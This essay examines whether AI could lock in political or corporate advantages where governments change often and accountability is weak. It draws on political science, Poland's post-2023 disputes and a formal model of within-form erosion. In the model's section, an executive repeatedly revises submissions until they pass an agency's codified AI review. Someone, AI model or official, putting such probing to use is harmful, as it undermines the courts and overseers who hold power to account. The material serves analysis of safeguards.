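# AI and lock-in risk in societies with frequent political turnover and weak accountability

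## What does lock-in mean, and what is the argument about unstable, weakly accountable societies?

Lock-in is a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse, even for people who later gain office or want to change it. Governments have begun to use AI to draft letters, summarise case files and turn policy into working instructions for officials. Some writers on AI and politics fear that such systems could produce lock-in, so that a party or company keeps its advantages long after voters have turned against it. They worry most about countries where rival coalitions often replace each other and few bodies can hold any of them to account. Others argue that frequent changes of government and competition among AI companies are the best protection against lock-in.

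### The terms

*Turnover* is the replacement of one governing party or coalition by another, as when residents of a block of flats vote out the committee that runs it and elect a rival group. *Accountability* is the capacity of voters, courts, legislatures, auditors and the press to find out what rulers do and to sanction or reverse it. The residents have this capacity if they can read the committee's accounts and cancel a contract that went to the chairman's cousin. *Entrenchment* is the process by which a group, policy or company makes itself hard to remove, as when the committee rewrites the house rules so that only a three-quarters vote can dismiss it. Entrenchment can lead to a condition called *lock-in*. For example, if the committee signs a twenty-year heating contract with a ruinous exit fee, every later committee has to keep paying even if it wants a different system.

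*Path dependence* is broader than any of these. It means that an early choice that could easily have gone another way shapes what comes after it. For example, the residents still cook with gas because the builder happened to lay gas pipes in 1970, though nobody intended this.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, treats lock-in as little more than a large amount of predictable path dependence. It uses a definition by the researchers Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of society locks in when uncertainty about its long-run form drops sharply. This definition deliberately includes rulers who could change course but never will. A narrower definition counts a feature as locked in only if it is hard to reverse even for someone who wants to. This is more useful for countries with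 frequent turnover, because turnover keeps bringing in people who want to reverse things, and a policy that survives only because one ruler likes it tends to end when that ruler leaves.

The word also means little unless we say how long the lock-in lasts. A choice may last *past the next election*, so that the successor (the government that takes office after a turnover) has to live with it for a term or two. It may last *for decades*, through several changes of government, like the heating contract. Or it may be *effectively permanent*. *Here Are The Pathways*, an essay on lock-in risk by the founder of Formation Research, reserves the term for this longest span, meaning centuries, millennia or more. Forethought describes how a shorter span could lead to a longer one, with a group that secures ten years in power using them to secure twenty more, and then forty. Still, evidence about one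 span does not carry over to another. A payroll system that nobody dares to replace for fifteen years is a real problem, but it is almost no evidence that a choice can be locked in for centuries.

### The argument

In its political form the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A government that expects to lose office wants its choices to outlast it.
2. Where accountability is weak, it can arrange this cheaply. No court strikes down the contract and no auditor publishes the price.
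3. AI supplies new means: software that checks official decisions against fixed criteria, surveillance that no police force could staff by hand, and automated work in place of officials who might have refused an order.
4. The results are costly to undo. The people who once did the work have left, the records sit in a format that only the new system reads, and a replacement would take longer than a term in office.
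5. So the interests that the outgoing government served stay entrenched after it has gone.

Only premises 3 and 4 involve AI. A minister who fills the civil service with party loyalists in his last month in office fits premises 1 and 2. Political scientists dispute how often governments behave as premise 1 says, since a departing government may prefer to take what it can and leave.

The argument looks weakest where premise 2 connects to premise 4. A government that no court restrains can sign whatever it likes, but an equally unrestrained successor can cancel what it signed. Lock-in requires something that constrains the successor but did not constrain its predecessor. In a country with weak courts, that is unlikely to be the law. The constraint has to come from elsewhere, such as money, missing staff, unreadable data or reliance on a foreign company. The argument therefore depends mostly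 on premise 4, which is a claim about software and contracts at least as much as about politics.

The market version of the argument does not need premise 1. A supplier, meaning a company that provides AI models, computing capacity or AI-based systems to a government or other customer, does not face elections and wants to keep the customer whoever holds office. Weak accountability helps it win contracts without open competition and keep the terms hidden. Each additional ministry that adopts its product raises the switching cost, which is everything a customer must spend or lose to replace one supplier with another. If the supplier stays through several changes of government, its engineers may come to know the state's systems better than any minister does. *Here Are The Pathways* includes a broader version, in which a handful of AI companies accumulate power through ordinary economic imbalance,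 without a coup or a plan. The political and market versions can also reinforce each other, because a government that wants its choices to last can give a long contract to a friendly supplier. A rival with a cheaper or better model can stop this process if the customer is able to switch.

### Binding a successor, or arming one

The numbered argument describes an incumbent (whoever holds office now) who binds a successor. But a successor can also misuse what an incumbent set up with no intention of binding anyone. For example, a well-meaning committee might put cameras in a stairwell after a burglary, and five years later a different committee might use them to watch residents who complain.

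The closest published statement of this second danger is political scientist Andrew Peterson's *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026). Peterson argues that because a language model's output is uncertain, an administration under law can use it only within a layer of fixed criteria, checks and records. This layer helps oversight, but it also draws a stable line between actions that pass review and actions that raise a flag. A later executive (the branch of government that carries out the law, headed by a president or prime minister) can learn where the line is and stay just inside it. His example is an executive that wants to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents. With human officers, it must persuade many people to read the rules selectively, and some of them will refuse or talk to the press. With an inherited AI review process, officials can revise a submission until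 it passes. Peterson adds that later democratic governments may find such procedures hard to undo, which would produce lock-in that no one intended. He uses this stylised example to motivate a formal model and does not present it as something that has happened.

The remedies for the two dangers conflict. AI systems should be easy for a new government to change or switch off, so that an incumbent cannot bind its successors, but hard to redirect, so that a successor cannot misuse what it inherits. A rule that gives every incoming cabinet full control over the state's AI solves the first problem and worsens the second.

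### Turnover without accountability, accountability without turnover

Political science has long treated turnover as a sign of health. The political scientist Adam Przeworski defined democracy in 1991 as "a system in which parties lose elections". Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* explains the puzzle this raises, which is why a defeated government leaves at all when it still commands the army and the ministries. Przeworski's answer is that leaving is in its own interest, because the rules are predictable, the results are not, and today's loser may win next time. Lock-in would weaken that reason. If the winner can fix its choices for decades, the loser gives up far more than one term and has less cause to accept defeat. Entrenchment might then end turnover rather than just persist through it.

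Turnover is not always orderly, either. Przeworski (2024), in *Democracy*, counts 555 elections and 320 coups through which power has changed hands since the Second World War. Przeworski (2014), in *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, studied more than 3,000 elections since 1788 and found that peaceful changes of government through elections have been rare, but that countries tend to keep the practice once they have adopted it.

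The best-known test of whether a new democracy has become established is the two-turnover test in Huntington's *The Third Wave* (1991), a study of the countries that became democracies after 1974. A democracy counts as consolidated if the party that wins the first election after the transition later loses and hands over power, and the new winners also hand over power peacefully after a later defeat. Two turnovers show that two rival groups of leaders will give up office, and that the public responds to failure by changing the rulers rather than the regime. The test is hard to pass, and by Huntington's count the United States did not clearly do so until 1840. By 1990, eight new democracies had held at least two national elections after their founding election, and six of them had passed.

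But the test measures only whether rulers leave, not whether anyone can constrain them while they are in office. Venezuelan voters removed the governing party at four presidential elections in a row between 1968 and 1983, and Huntington cited the country for its citizens' loyalty to elections even when they despised the results. Yet *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026) places Venezuela in the lowest group in the world for 2025.

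That report comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project that turns the judgments of several thousand country experts into scores. *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) uses V-Dem data to measure three kinds of accountability: vertical, which citizens exercise through elections and parties; horizontal, which courts, legislatures and oversight bodies exercise; and diagonal, which the media and civil society exercise. The three mostly rise and fall together across 177 states and territories from 1900 to 2016, but the link between vertical and horizontal accountability is the weakest, with a correlation of 0.72. V-Dem's policy brief *Political Accountability* reports that high vertical accountability appears before high levels of the other kinds, so a young democracy may have working elections for years before it has working courts.

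Frequent turnover and weak accountability are therefore separate conditions, and there are real countries with each of the four combinations. Denmark's score in the table comes from *Government accountability*, a ranking that republishes V-Dem's overall accountability index.

| | Stronger accountability | Weaker accountability |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent turnover** | Denmark, 2011–2024. The governing bloc changed in 2011, 2015 and 2019. Accountability score of 1.992 in 2024, the highest in the European Union. | United States, 2017–2025. The presidency changed party in 2017, 2021 and 2025. V-Dem's liberal democracy score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in the last year. |
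| **Rare turnover** | Japan, 1955–1990. One party governed throughout. Huntington calls it a democracy that never effectively had an electoral turnover. | Belarus, 1994–2025. One president throughout. In the lowest group on V-Dem's liberal democracy index for 2025. |

The placings are not equally secure. Japan's rests on Huntington's judgment rather than a score, and the other three rest on scores from the end of the period. The American placing is the most open to challenge, because its score of 0.57 is still well above the world average of 0.372, so "weakened" describes it better than "weak". Most of the alternation also took place before the score fell. The case is useful because it clearly separates the two conditions. Nord and colleagues find that legislative constraints on the president lost a third of their value in 2025 and reached their lowest point in over a century, while the electoral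 measures held steady. Four of V-Dem's principal investigators accept the American figures, although they criticise the report's language as inflated in a commentary printed with it. Bangladesh between 1991 and 2008 would be a purer example, since voters threw out the governing party at every regular election, but the low horizontal accountability score that Lührmann and colleagues discuss is for 2016, when the alternation had stopped.

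Countries also move between cells. Hungarian voters removed their government in 1994, 1998, 2002 and 2010, more times than Huntington's test requires. The party that won in 2010 was still in office in 2024, when Hungary had the lowest accountability score in the European Union, 0.434.

The numbered argument applies to societies with frequent turnover and weaker accountability. In Belarus premise 1 hardly applies, because a ruler who does not expect to lose has no successor to bind, and the question there is whether AI helps him to stay. Even in the societies the argument fits, a government that expects defeat has a motive to entrench its choices but little time to do so, and power soon passes to someone with a motive to undo them. Such undoing has often succeeded. Nord and colleagues report that countries have reversed roughly 70 per cent of the episodes of democratic decline in the current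 worldwide wave, mostly around the end of the first electoral cycle. In their commentary, V-Dem's investigators call the start and end dates of such episodes arbitrary in many respects, so the figure is rough, and much of it reflects years before governments had language models.

Turnover is not a dependable substitute for accountability. *Replacement and Reputation* (2025), a formal model of voters and politicians, describes a trap of excessive turnover in which officeholders with a good record start to coast on it, voters rationally replace them, and the country never gets the conduct it could have had. The model is about effort in office, not entrenchment, but it shows that voters can replace officeholders often and still have little control over them. Huntington worried that voters in these same countries, after replacing one failed government after another, may at some point run out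 of alternatives and turn against the system that let them choose.

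## Does the prospect of losing office lead governments to bind their successors?

The AI lock-in argument assumes that a government that expects to lose office wants its choices to outlast it. Economists and political scientists have studied this assumption since the late 1980s. They have described several ways an incumbent can constrain its successors, but they disagree about which incumbents use them and when.

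### Debt, agencies, procedures and courts

The simplest way for a government to bind its successor is to borrow money and spend it before leaving office. *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1990) models two parties that alternate in office and disagree about how to divide public spending between two goods. Suppose one party cares only about roads and the other only about clinics. If the roads party is sure of re-election, it has no reason to borrow too much, because it will have to repay the loan by giving up roads later. If it expects to lose, it can borrow to build more roads now and leave the clinics party to repay the loan by closing clinics, which the roads party does not value. Debt therefore rises above the level an impartial planner would choose, and it rises further when the parties disagree more and when the incumbent is less likely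 to win again.

Alesina and Tabellini assume that the successor honours the debt. In practice, lenders can enforce repayment even where domestic courts are weak, because a government that defaults finds it hard to borrow again. Debt is thus an early example of a constraint on successors that does not depend on judges, which the lock-in argument requires in a weakly accountable country.

A government can also design an agency to be hard for the government's opponents to take over. In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, Terry Moe (1989) argues that an agency's creators know their rivals may one day control it, so they protect it with detailed rules, fixed terms of office and limits on whom a later president can appoint. These protections also make the agency clumsy, and opponents whose votes the creators need demand features that weaken it further. Moe concludes that "American public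 bureaucracy is not designed to be effective". The protections do seem to work, since David Lewis, in *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, found that American agencies insulated from the president tend to outlast those that are not.

Moe's reasoning suggests that any group in office that fears defeat will insulate its policies from its successors. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation*, by the political scientist Rui de Figueiredo (2002), revised this theory with a model in which two groups compete for office repeatedly. In the model, if few bodies can block a decision, the groups are most likely to cooperate rather than insulate when their chances of winning the next election are closest to equal.

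As a simplified example, suppose that a term is worth 1 to a group if only its own programme runs, 0 if only its rival's runs, and 0.6 if both programmes survive under a truce. Without a truce, a group that wins half the elections averages 0.5 per term, so both groups prefer the truce. A group that wins 80 per cent of elections averages 0.8 without a truce, so it has no reason to accept one.

De Figueiredo found that where many bodies can block a decision, only electorally weak groups insulate their policies from later change. These groups seldom govern, so they protect their policies while they can, whereas a group that usually wins can expect to return to power and undo its opponents' changes. In an earlier version of the paper, he found that when the electoral contest is close, either both groups insulate their policies or neither does.

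The model predicts the most restraint when each election has near-even odds and few bodies can block a decision. Societies with frequent turnover and weak accountability often meet both conditions, which is a difficulty for the lock-in argument. But mutual restraint lasts only if each side expects to return to office and trusts the other to reciprocate. Neither side has much reason to hold back where a defeated minister may go to prison or the next change of power may be a coup.

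Administrative procedures are a less visible way to bind successors. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987) argue in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* that legislators choose the rules an agency must follow so that its decisions keep favouring the groups that backed the original law, without politicians having to intervene in individual cases. They call this stacking the deck. For example, American law protects patients who fear bad drugs by requiring a company to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, whereas the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left it to the regulator to prove that a chemical was dangerous, which favoured chemical companies.

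This theory is the closest of the four to the worry about AI, because software that checks decisions against fixed criteria is also a procedure. Evidence is mixed on whether procedures work as their designers intend. Steven Balla, in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, studied public comments on a reform of how Medicare, the American health programme for older people, pays doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was meant to help. Neal Woods surveyed administrators in American states and found that where rules had to pass a formal analysis of costs or risks, administrators thought elected politicians had less influence over them, so a procedure may constrain everyone, including the people who wrote it.

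Finally, a government can strengthen the courts. In *Judicial Review in New Democracies*, Ginsburg (2003) studied the constitutional courts of Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia. He argues that politicians who may soon be in opposition want a court that can restrain the winner, as a form of insurance, and that those who expect to keep winning have less use for one. In *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, he tested this idea on Eastern Europe by comparing the design of each country's court with the strength of the largest party in its legislature.

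Maria Popova proposes nearly the opposite in *Judges and Politicians* for countries that are neither settled democracies nor settled autocracies. She argues that political competition there makes courts less independent, because a weak incumbent needs obedient judges more than a strong one does. Unlike the politicians Ginsburg describes, who are planning for life after defeat, these incumbents still hope to avoid it. If Popova is right, a weakly accountable government that expects to lose will first use whatever it controls to stay in office, and will consider binding its successor only if that fails.

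### An invented example

A small calculation shows how these considerations fit together. All its numbers are invented. A government has a policy that is worth *B* to it in the next term. It loses office with probability *p*. If it sets up a binding device now, the policy survives a defeat with probability *q*, whereas without the device the successor cancels it. The device costs *K* to set up, and *A* is the sanction the government can expect for doing so, such as a court ruling or a scandal. The government binds its successor when

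*p* × *q* × *B* > *K* + *A*.

In every row of the table *B* is 100.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | *K* | *A* | Expected gain | Cost | Binds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close election | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 0 | 25 | 15 | Yes |
| Safe election | 0.2 | 0.5 | 15 | 0 | 10 | 15 | No |
| Close election, likely sanction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 12 | 25 | 27 | No |
| Safe election, cheaper device | 0.2 | 0.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 | Yes |
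| Close election, likely sanction, sturdier device | 0.5 | 0.6 | 15 | 12 | 30 | 27 | Yes |
| Close election, device easier to undo | 0.5 | 0.25 | 15 | 0 | 12.5 | 15 | No |

The first three rows contain the ordinary political argument that fear of defeat makes binding worthwhile and accountability deters it. AI might change the result through *K*, *q* or *A*. It might lower *K*, because writing a policy into software that every office uses could be cheaper than filling those offices with loyal staff. It might raise *q* if the successor cannot run the state without the system, or lower *q* if a new government can use AI to read old code and move records into a replacement. It could also change *A* in either direction, because automated decisions can leave detailed logs for auditors, but a supplier can block an audit by claiming trade secrets. These directions are guesses, and the table shows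 only that modest changes would be enough to alter a government's choice.

The example covers one change of government. If the device must survive three hostile successors, each with an even chance of removing it, *q* falls to 0.125. A device that is quite likely to outlast the next election may therefore be unlikely to last for decades, unless it becomes harder to remove with age.

### Turnover as a restraint

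A government often protects a policy because somebody has paid for it, and the buyer also has to consider the next election. The formula leaves out the buyer's choice, which Milanovic, Hoff and Horowitz (2010) analyse in *Turnover in Power as a Restraint on Investing in Influence*. A firm that pays for tailored laws or friendly court rulings wants protection that lasts for years, but the politicians who sell it can deliver only while they hold power. If they are likely to lose power, the firm gets less for its money. It could pay every party, but that is expensive, and some parties may refuse on ideological grounds. When turnover becomes routine, more firms should therefore give up on buying favours and want impartial rules instead.

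In their model, a firm that buys influence earns a return *R* in the first period. In the second it earns *R* again if its patron survives, and suffers a loss *L* if the patron falls, perhaps because the new government punishes it. Leaving aside the discount on future money, the expected payoff is

*R* + (1 − *p*) × *R* − *p* × *L*.

If, for illustration, *R* is 10 and *L* is 20, the firm expects to gain 5 when *p* is 0.5 and to lose 4 when *p* is 0.8. So a higher chance of defeat gives the government more reason to bind its successor but the firm less reason to pay for it.

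This result assumes that favours end when the patron loses office. Suppose instead that a binding device preserves the firm's privilege after a defeat with probability 0.5, as in the earlier example. At *p* = 0.8 the firm now expects to gain 8, so it pays for the privilege. Turnover discourages firms from buying influence only while successors can cancel the favours their predecessors sold. If AI made favours harder to cancel, it would weaken this restraint too.

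Milanovic and colleagues tested their idea on 27 postcommunist countries. They compared the number of changes of power in each country between 1989 and 2006 with its score on a World Bank index of the rule of law, in which one unit is a standard deviation across all countries. Countries with at most one change of power by the end of 1995 had an average score of −0.83 in 2006, while those with two or more averaged about zero. After adjusting for income, war, fuel exports, democracy and years of communist rule, they found that each additional change of power was associated with a score 0.22 higher. Each additional change before 1996 was associated with a score 0.28 higher in 2006.

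Good government may make turnover easier, rather than turnover improving government. To address this, they used literacy before communist rule and urbanisation around 1990 to predict turnover, assuming that neither affects the rule of law in any other way. The estimate rose to 0.63. But they concede that literacy may have its own lasting effect on government, and urbanisation predicted turnover poorly. The scores also changed too little within each country to test whether a country improved after a turnover. Most of the countries with few turnovers were former Soviet republics with no prospect of joining the European Union, so the effect of turnover is hard to separate from that of geography.

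Their theory also leaves out politicians who take what they can because they expect to leave soon. Milanovic and colleagues cite research on about 100 countries by Filipe Campante and others, who found that corruption is high both where governments are very secure and where they are very insecure. Firms buy favours from secure rulers, while insecure rulers steal. This theft does damage, but it binds successors only by leaving them less money.

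*Electoral Turnovers* (Marx, Pons and Rollet, 2024) has a better design for separating cause from effect. It identifies the incumbent in 2,488 national elections between 1946 and 2018, and compares countries where the incumbent barely lost with countries where it barely won. These countries should be alike on average apart from the result. Over the next four years, countries that changed their government improved by 0.27 standard deviations on an index of economic performance and by 0.28 on a wider index that adds human development and democracy. Most of the economic gain came from lower inflation and more trade, and growth in income per head hardly changed.

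Marx and colleagues also found that perceived corruption was lower after turnovers. The improvement was small at first and grew during the term, which makes it less likely that experts were just giving a new government the benefit of the doubt. However, the improvement on an index of reported corruption incidents was not statistically significant.

The most relevant comparison for weakly accountable societies is between countries with weak and strong checks on the executive. The gain on the wider index was 0.33 in countries with weaker courts and legislatures and 0.15 in those with stronger ones. The working-paper version of *Electoral Turnovers* highlighted this contrast in its abstract. The published abstract rightly omits it, since a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. It is safer to conclude that turnover helps in both groups.

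Marx and colleagues found that challengers changed the level of state spending, taxes and debt more than re-elected incumbents did, by 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure, although the estimate is only weakly significant. If incumbents usually managed to bind their successors, a change of government should make little difference to policy, so new governments seem to have real freedom over budgets. The finding is weaker evidence about policies written into an agency's procedures, and the elections all took place before governments began to use language models.

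### Insulation that protects citizens

Tying a successor's hands can also protect voters, who rely on officials whom the winner of an election cannot dismiss, such as the people who count the votes. Issacharoff (2019) describes how courts in places as different as Taiwan and North Carolina have stopped entrenched officeholders from weakening the elections that could remove them. Courts can do this only if those officeholders cannot replace the judges first.

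Political turnover can also lead governments to insulate institutions, even though turnover is supposed to make such insulation dangerous. Milanovic and colleagues cite Anna Grzymala-Busse's comparison of four post-communist countries. Poland and Hungary, where parties alternated often, shielded their civil service and courts from the governing party and made party funding public. The Czech Republic and Slovakia, where governments lasted longer, did neither. This fits Ginsburg's insurance theory and suggests that fear of defeat can lead governments to build checks that serve everybody.

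Ginsburg notes in *Courts and New Democracies* that courts have sometimes guaranteed the interests of departing autocrats and sometimes helped a new democracy take hold. A useful test for any body insulated from later governments is whether it keeps later choices open or closes them. An election commission that no minister can dismiss helps voters reverse an earlier choice, but if a regulator has the same protection and its rules favour one company, voters lose a choice. Many institutions do some of both, and rival parties will describe the same court in opposite terms.

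### Poland after 2023

Polish governments have tried to bind their successors twice in a decade, with different results. In October 2015 the outgoing centrist majority in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elected five judges to the Constitutional Tribunal less than three weeks before an election it was about to lose. Two of the seats would fall vacant only after the new parliament had met. The national-conservative party Law and Justice won the election. Its ally, President Andrzej Duda, refused to swear in any of the five judges, and the new Sejm elected five of its own. The Tribunal ruled that three of the original five had been validly elected, but those three never took their seats.

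Law and Justice then governed for eight years and did much more to shape the courts. By 2023 its majority had elected every judge on the Tribunal to nine-year terms. Under a 2017 law, the Sejm also chose most members of the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges. Well over two thousand judges were appointed or promoted through this council.

Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023, and a coalition under Donald Tusk took office that December with a promise to undo these changes. The coalition held 248 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, enough to pass a law but short of the three-fifths majority that can override a presidential veto. When parliament passed a bill in 2024 to reform the council, Duda, who was still president, referred it to the Constitutional Tribunal, whose judges the previous majority had chosen. In June 2025 voters elected Karol Nawrocki, another president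 backed by Law and Justice.

The coalition moved faster where it did not need a new law, but the legality of these moves was disputed. In December 2023 the culture minister used company law to replace the managers of public television and radio, bypassing a media council that the previous government had set up to make such appointments. The justice minister could not dismiss the national prosecutor without the president's consent, so in January 2024 he declared that the prosecutor's appointment had never been valid. The government also stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings in the official journal.

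Some of the previous government's hold on these bodies ends as the terms of the people it chose expire. The first Tribunal judges whom Law and Justice elected reached the end of their terms in December 2024, and the four-year term of the council members it chose in 2022 ended in May 2026. Existing law lets the current Sejm choose their replacements. But President Nawrocki can veto legislation until his term ends in August 2030, well past the parliamentary election due in autumn 2027. In late 2026, the coalition can therefore change the membership of these bodies much more easily than the laws that govern them.

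Milanovic and colleagues count a turnover as complete only when every body with a strong veto changes hands, so by their rule Poland did not complete one in 2023. The new majority had the president on its side in 2015 but not in 2023, which explains part of the difference between the two attempts. The rest comes from how far each successor was willing to go. Law and Justice largely ignored the judges its predecessors had elected, while Tusk's coalition had campaigned on restoring the rule of law and could not disregard judges and vetoes so freely without discrediting its cause. Legal devices bind scrupulous successors more tightly, so where scrupulous and unscrupulous governments alternate, the unscrupulous ones have more to gain from using them.

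## Can a new government exploit the AI procedures it inherits?

The bodies that Law and Justice left in Poland obstructed a successor that wanted to change them. A successor may instead like what it inherits and use it for its own ends. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, preprint, April 2026) presents a formal model of when a later government could exploit the fixed rules around an agency's AI.

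### Why an agency needs fixed rules around an AI model

Unlike a tax table, a language model may give a different answer when a clerk rewords the same question. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) asked six low-cost models whether sample conversations met twelve rules for good counselling, each written in pairs of wordings with the same meaning. On average, a model gave different verdicts on two wordings of the same rule in 11 to 15 per cent of cases. The study is small and measures only consistency, because no human judged the conversations. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, changed its verdict in at most 3.5 per cent of the test cases Han and Kim constructed. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of 880 items, rewording a request also reduced agreement across twenty-five models on all four tasks, but the effect was large enough to matter in practice on only two.

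Models also tend to decide cases when they should ask for more information. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department to write unemployment claims, some of which lacked a fact that the law requires. They gave four AI products the statutes and the official guidance. On the incomplete claims, the products were right 15 per cent of the time on average, because they usually ruled on eligibility anyway. When the researchers made a model go through a checklist of missing facts before deciding, it reached 89 per cent accuracy across all claims, complete and incomplete.

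Officials cannot simply act on raw outputs like these, because people can challenge a decision in court, and the agency then has to show that it had reasons and treated similar cases alike. Peterson describes a layer of rules between the model and the decision. This is codification, which turns review into fixed, repeatable criteria that a machine can apply. For example, the model might score each proposed action from 0 to 1 for compliance with the law. The agency passes anything above 0.8, flags anything below 0.4 and sends the rest to a person. It also requires written reasons and keeps a log.

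The layer has to become more rigid as the system grows. Suppose an agency has enough staff to review 10 per cent of its cases by hand. If AI screens 20 per cent of the agency's cases, staff can review half of those. If AI screens 80 per cent, staff can review only one in eight, so the agency has to narrow the band of uncertain scores that go to staff and let fixed thresholds settle more cases.

Rigid criteria are easier to learn. Suppose the committee in the block of flats buys software that checks every proposed expense against the house rules. The software stops a chairman who tries to pay his cousin from the repair fund, and it logs the attempt. A more patient chairman can submit a proposal, see whether it passes, and revise it. If the criteria stay the same, each answer helps him write the next proposal. The residents can read the log too, but they learn more slowly because they don't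 submit proposals every week.

Officials could also learn what older rule-based software would allow, but that software usually handled narrow tasks. Language models can screen many kinds of decision, so the layer of fixed rules around them can spread across a government. More consistent models may not remove the problem, because an insider can learn just as easily from a model that gives the same answer every time without fixed rules.

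### The three stages of Peterson's model

The model starts with the safeguards a country already has, written *r*. Peterson includes three kinds: limits on how many versions of a proposal political leaders can submit, separation between the people who test proposals and those who carry them out, and courts or other bodies that can quickly reverse a harmful decision.

A government acting in good faith then chooses the scale of AI adoption, *x*, which is the share of official decisions that go through AI review, and the level of codification, *s*. Both run from 0 to 1 in the examples below. Larger systems need more codification for the staffing reason given above, so each scale has a minimum *s*.

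Finally, an autocrat may win office and inherit the arrangement. Peterson assumes this ruler wants to weaken the institutions that can contest or reverse executive decisions. If the ruler succeeds, elections may continue, but courts and other overseers can no longer reliably stop the executive. Peterson calls this democratic failure.

The autocrat has two options. *Overt abuse* means breaking the rules openly, and *F*0 is the chance of getting away with it. *Within-form erosion* means weakening the checks on power through steps that each pass formal review. It relies on actions that lawyers could plausibly defend or attack.

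### How small chances add up

Suppose that each attempt at within-form erosion has a one in a thousand chance of passing review, doing real harm and surviving challenge. If a government can make 20 attempts at each of 50 review points, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 per cent. If safeguards allow only 10 attempts at each point, the chance falls to 39 per cent.

Peterson replaces this calculation with a simpler formula:

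Within-form success = 1 − exp(−*μ*), where *μ* = *μ*0 + *η* × *x* × *s*.

Here *μ* is the average number of harmful actions that would pass review and last long enough to matter, and exp(−*μ*) is the chance that there are none. *μ*0 covers weaknesses that exist without standardised AI review. *η* measures how much each increase in scale and codification adds to *μ*, and stronger safeguards reduce it. In an appendix, Peterson calculates *η* by multiplying the number of attempts, the ease of turning test results into policy, and the chance that a harmful action survives challenge, so halving any one of these halves *η*.

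Peterson estimates none of these quantities, so the values in the table are invented. In every row *μ*0 is 0.05.

| System | *x* | *s* | *η* | Within-form success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 16% |
| Small, stronger safeguards | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Large | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 54% |
| Large, stronger safeguards | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 34% |

Peterson's first proposition is that within-form success rises with scale and codification and falls with safeguards. The table also shows that the same safeguard reduces risk more in a large system, by 20 percentage points rather than 5 or 6.

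A government can also use the proposition to find the scale of AI review at which the risk passes the level it considers unacceptable. If that level is 50 per cent, with *s* at 0.9 and *η* at 1, the risk passes it once AI reviews about 71 per cent of decisions. With *η* at 0.5, the risk stays below 50 per cent even if AI reviews everything.

The risk in the formula rises gradually, although Peterson describes it as rising sharply past such a threshold. If codification rises in step with scale, so that *s* equals *x*, the risk is 19 per cent at a scale of 0.4, 34 per cent at 0.6 and 50 per cent at 0.8. The threshold is a level of risk that somebody has chosen, so a government that waited for a visible turning point could wait too long.

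The formula also treats review points as independent. Peterson argues that shared software makes expansion more dangerous than the formula implies, because an approach that works in one agency may work in others. But shared software could also make a first success less likely, since a proposal blocked in one agency would probably be blocked elsewhere too. Review failures might then be rarer but affect more agencies at once.

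### When more codification becomes harmful

Codification makes overt abuse harder because clear rules and records expose it. To include this benefit, Peterson combines the two routes:

*F* = 1 − (1 − *F*0) × exp(−*μ*).

*F* is the chance of democratic failure if an autocrat takes office. Democracy survives only if both overt abuse and within-form erosion fail. If there is a one in twenty chance that the next government is autocratic, an *F* of 58 per cent means an overall risk of about 3 per cent. In the model, adopting AI does not change the chance that an autocrat wins.

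The second proposition concerns diminishing returns. Early codification stops blatant violations, but later rounds add less protection because most of those violations are already hard to commit. Every increase in codification also makes the approval line easier to learn. Under Peterson's assumptions, further codification can therefore switch from protective to harmful, but only once.

Suppose that *F*0 = 0.5 × exp(−3*s*), so that overt abuse succeeds half the time without codification and about 2 per cent of the time with full codification. With *μ*0 at 0.05, the formula gives these values of *F*:

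| System | No codification | Lowest risk | Full codification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (*x* = 0.8, *η* = 1) | 52% | 40%, at *s* = 0.29 | 58% |
| Large, stronger safeguards (*x* = 0.8, *η* = 0.5) | 52% | 31%, at *s* = 0.48 | 38% |
| Small (*x* = 0.2, *η* = 1) | 52% | 22%, at *s* = 0.69 | 24% |

Full codification leaves the country worse off than no codification in the large system with weaker safeguards, but codification is almost entirely beneficial in the small system. The second proposition is therefore mainly a warning about large systems with weak safeguards and gives little reason to oppose clear rules in general.

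Peterson then separates auditability from insider-facing standardisation, although the two usually occur together. *Auditability* is how easily overseers can see and challenge what the government did. *Insider-facing standardisation* is how stable the approval line is for the people who submit proposals. In this version of the model, more auditability always reduces the risk of failure and more standardisation always increases it. If the large system with weaker safeguards had perfect records while its standardisation stayed at 0.29, *F* would be 26 per cent instead of 40.

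Legal scholar Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, is more optimistic about AI in government, largely because he thinks it can improve what Peterson calls auditability. He proposes that agencies keep a file on each important AI system, recording its purpose, tests, changes and responsible officials. Courts, legislators and the public could use their own AI tools to examine agency decisions that are now too long or technical for them to follow. In Peterson's terms, overseers would then catch more overt abuse and reverse harmful decisions sooner.

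Caputo concedes that AI cannot make legislators oversee agencies if they do not want to, which is a serious limitation where accountability is already weak. He also wants courts to defer to agencies that have audited their AI systems against set standards. Such standards would help judges who cannot assess the software themselves, but an agency could learn to satisfy an audit just as it learns to satisfy a review.

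### Pressure to modernise, and incomplete repair

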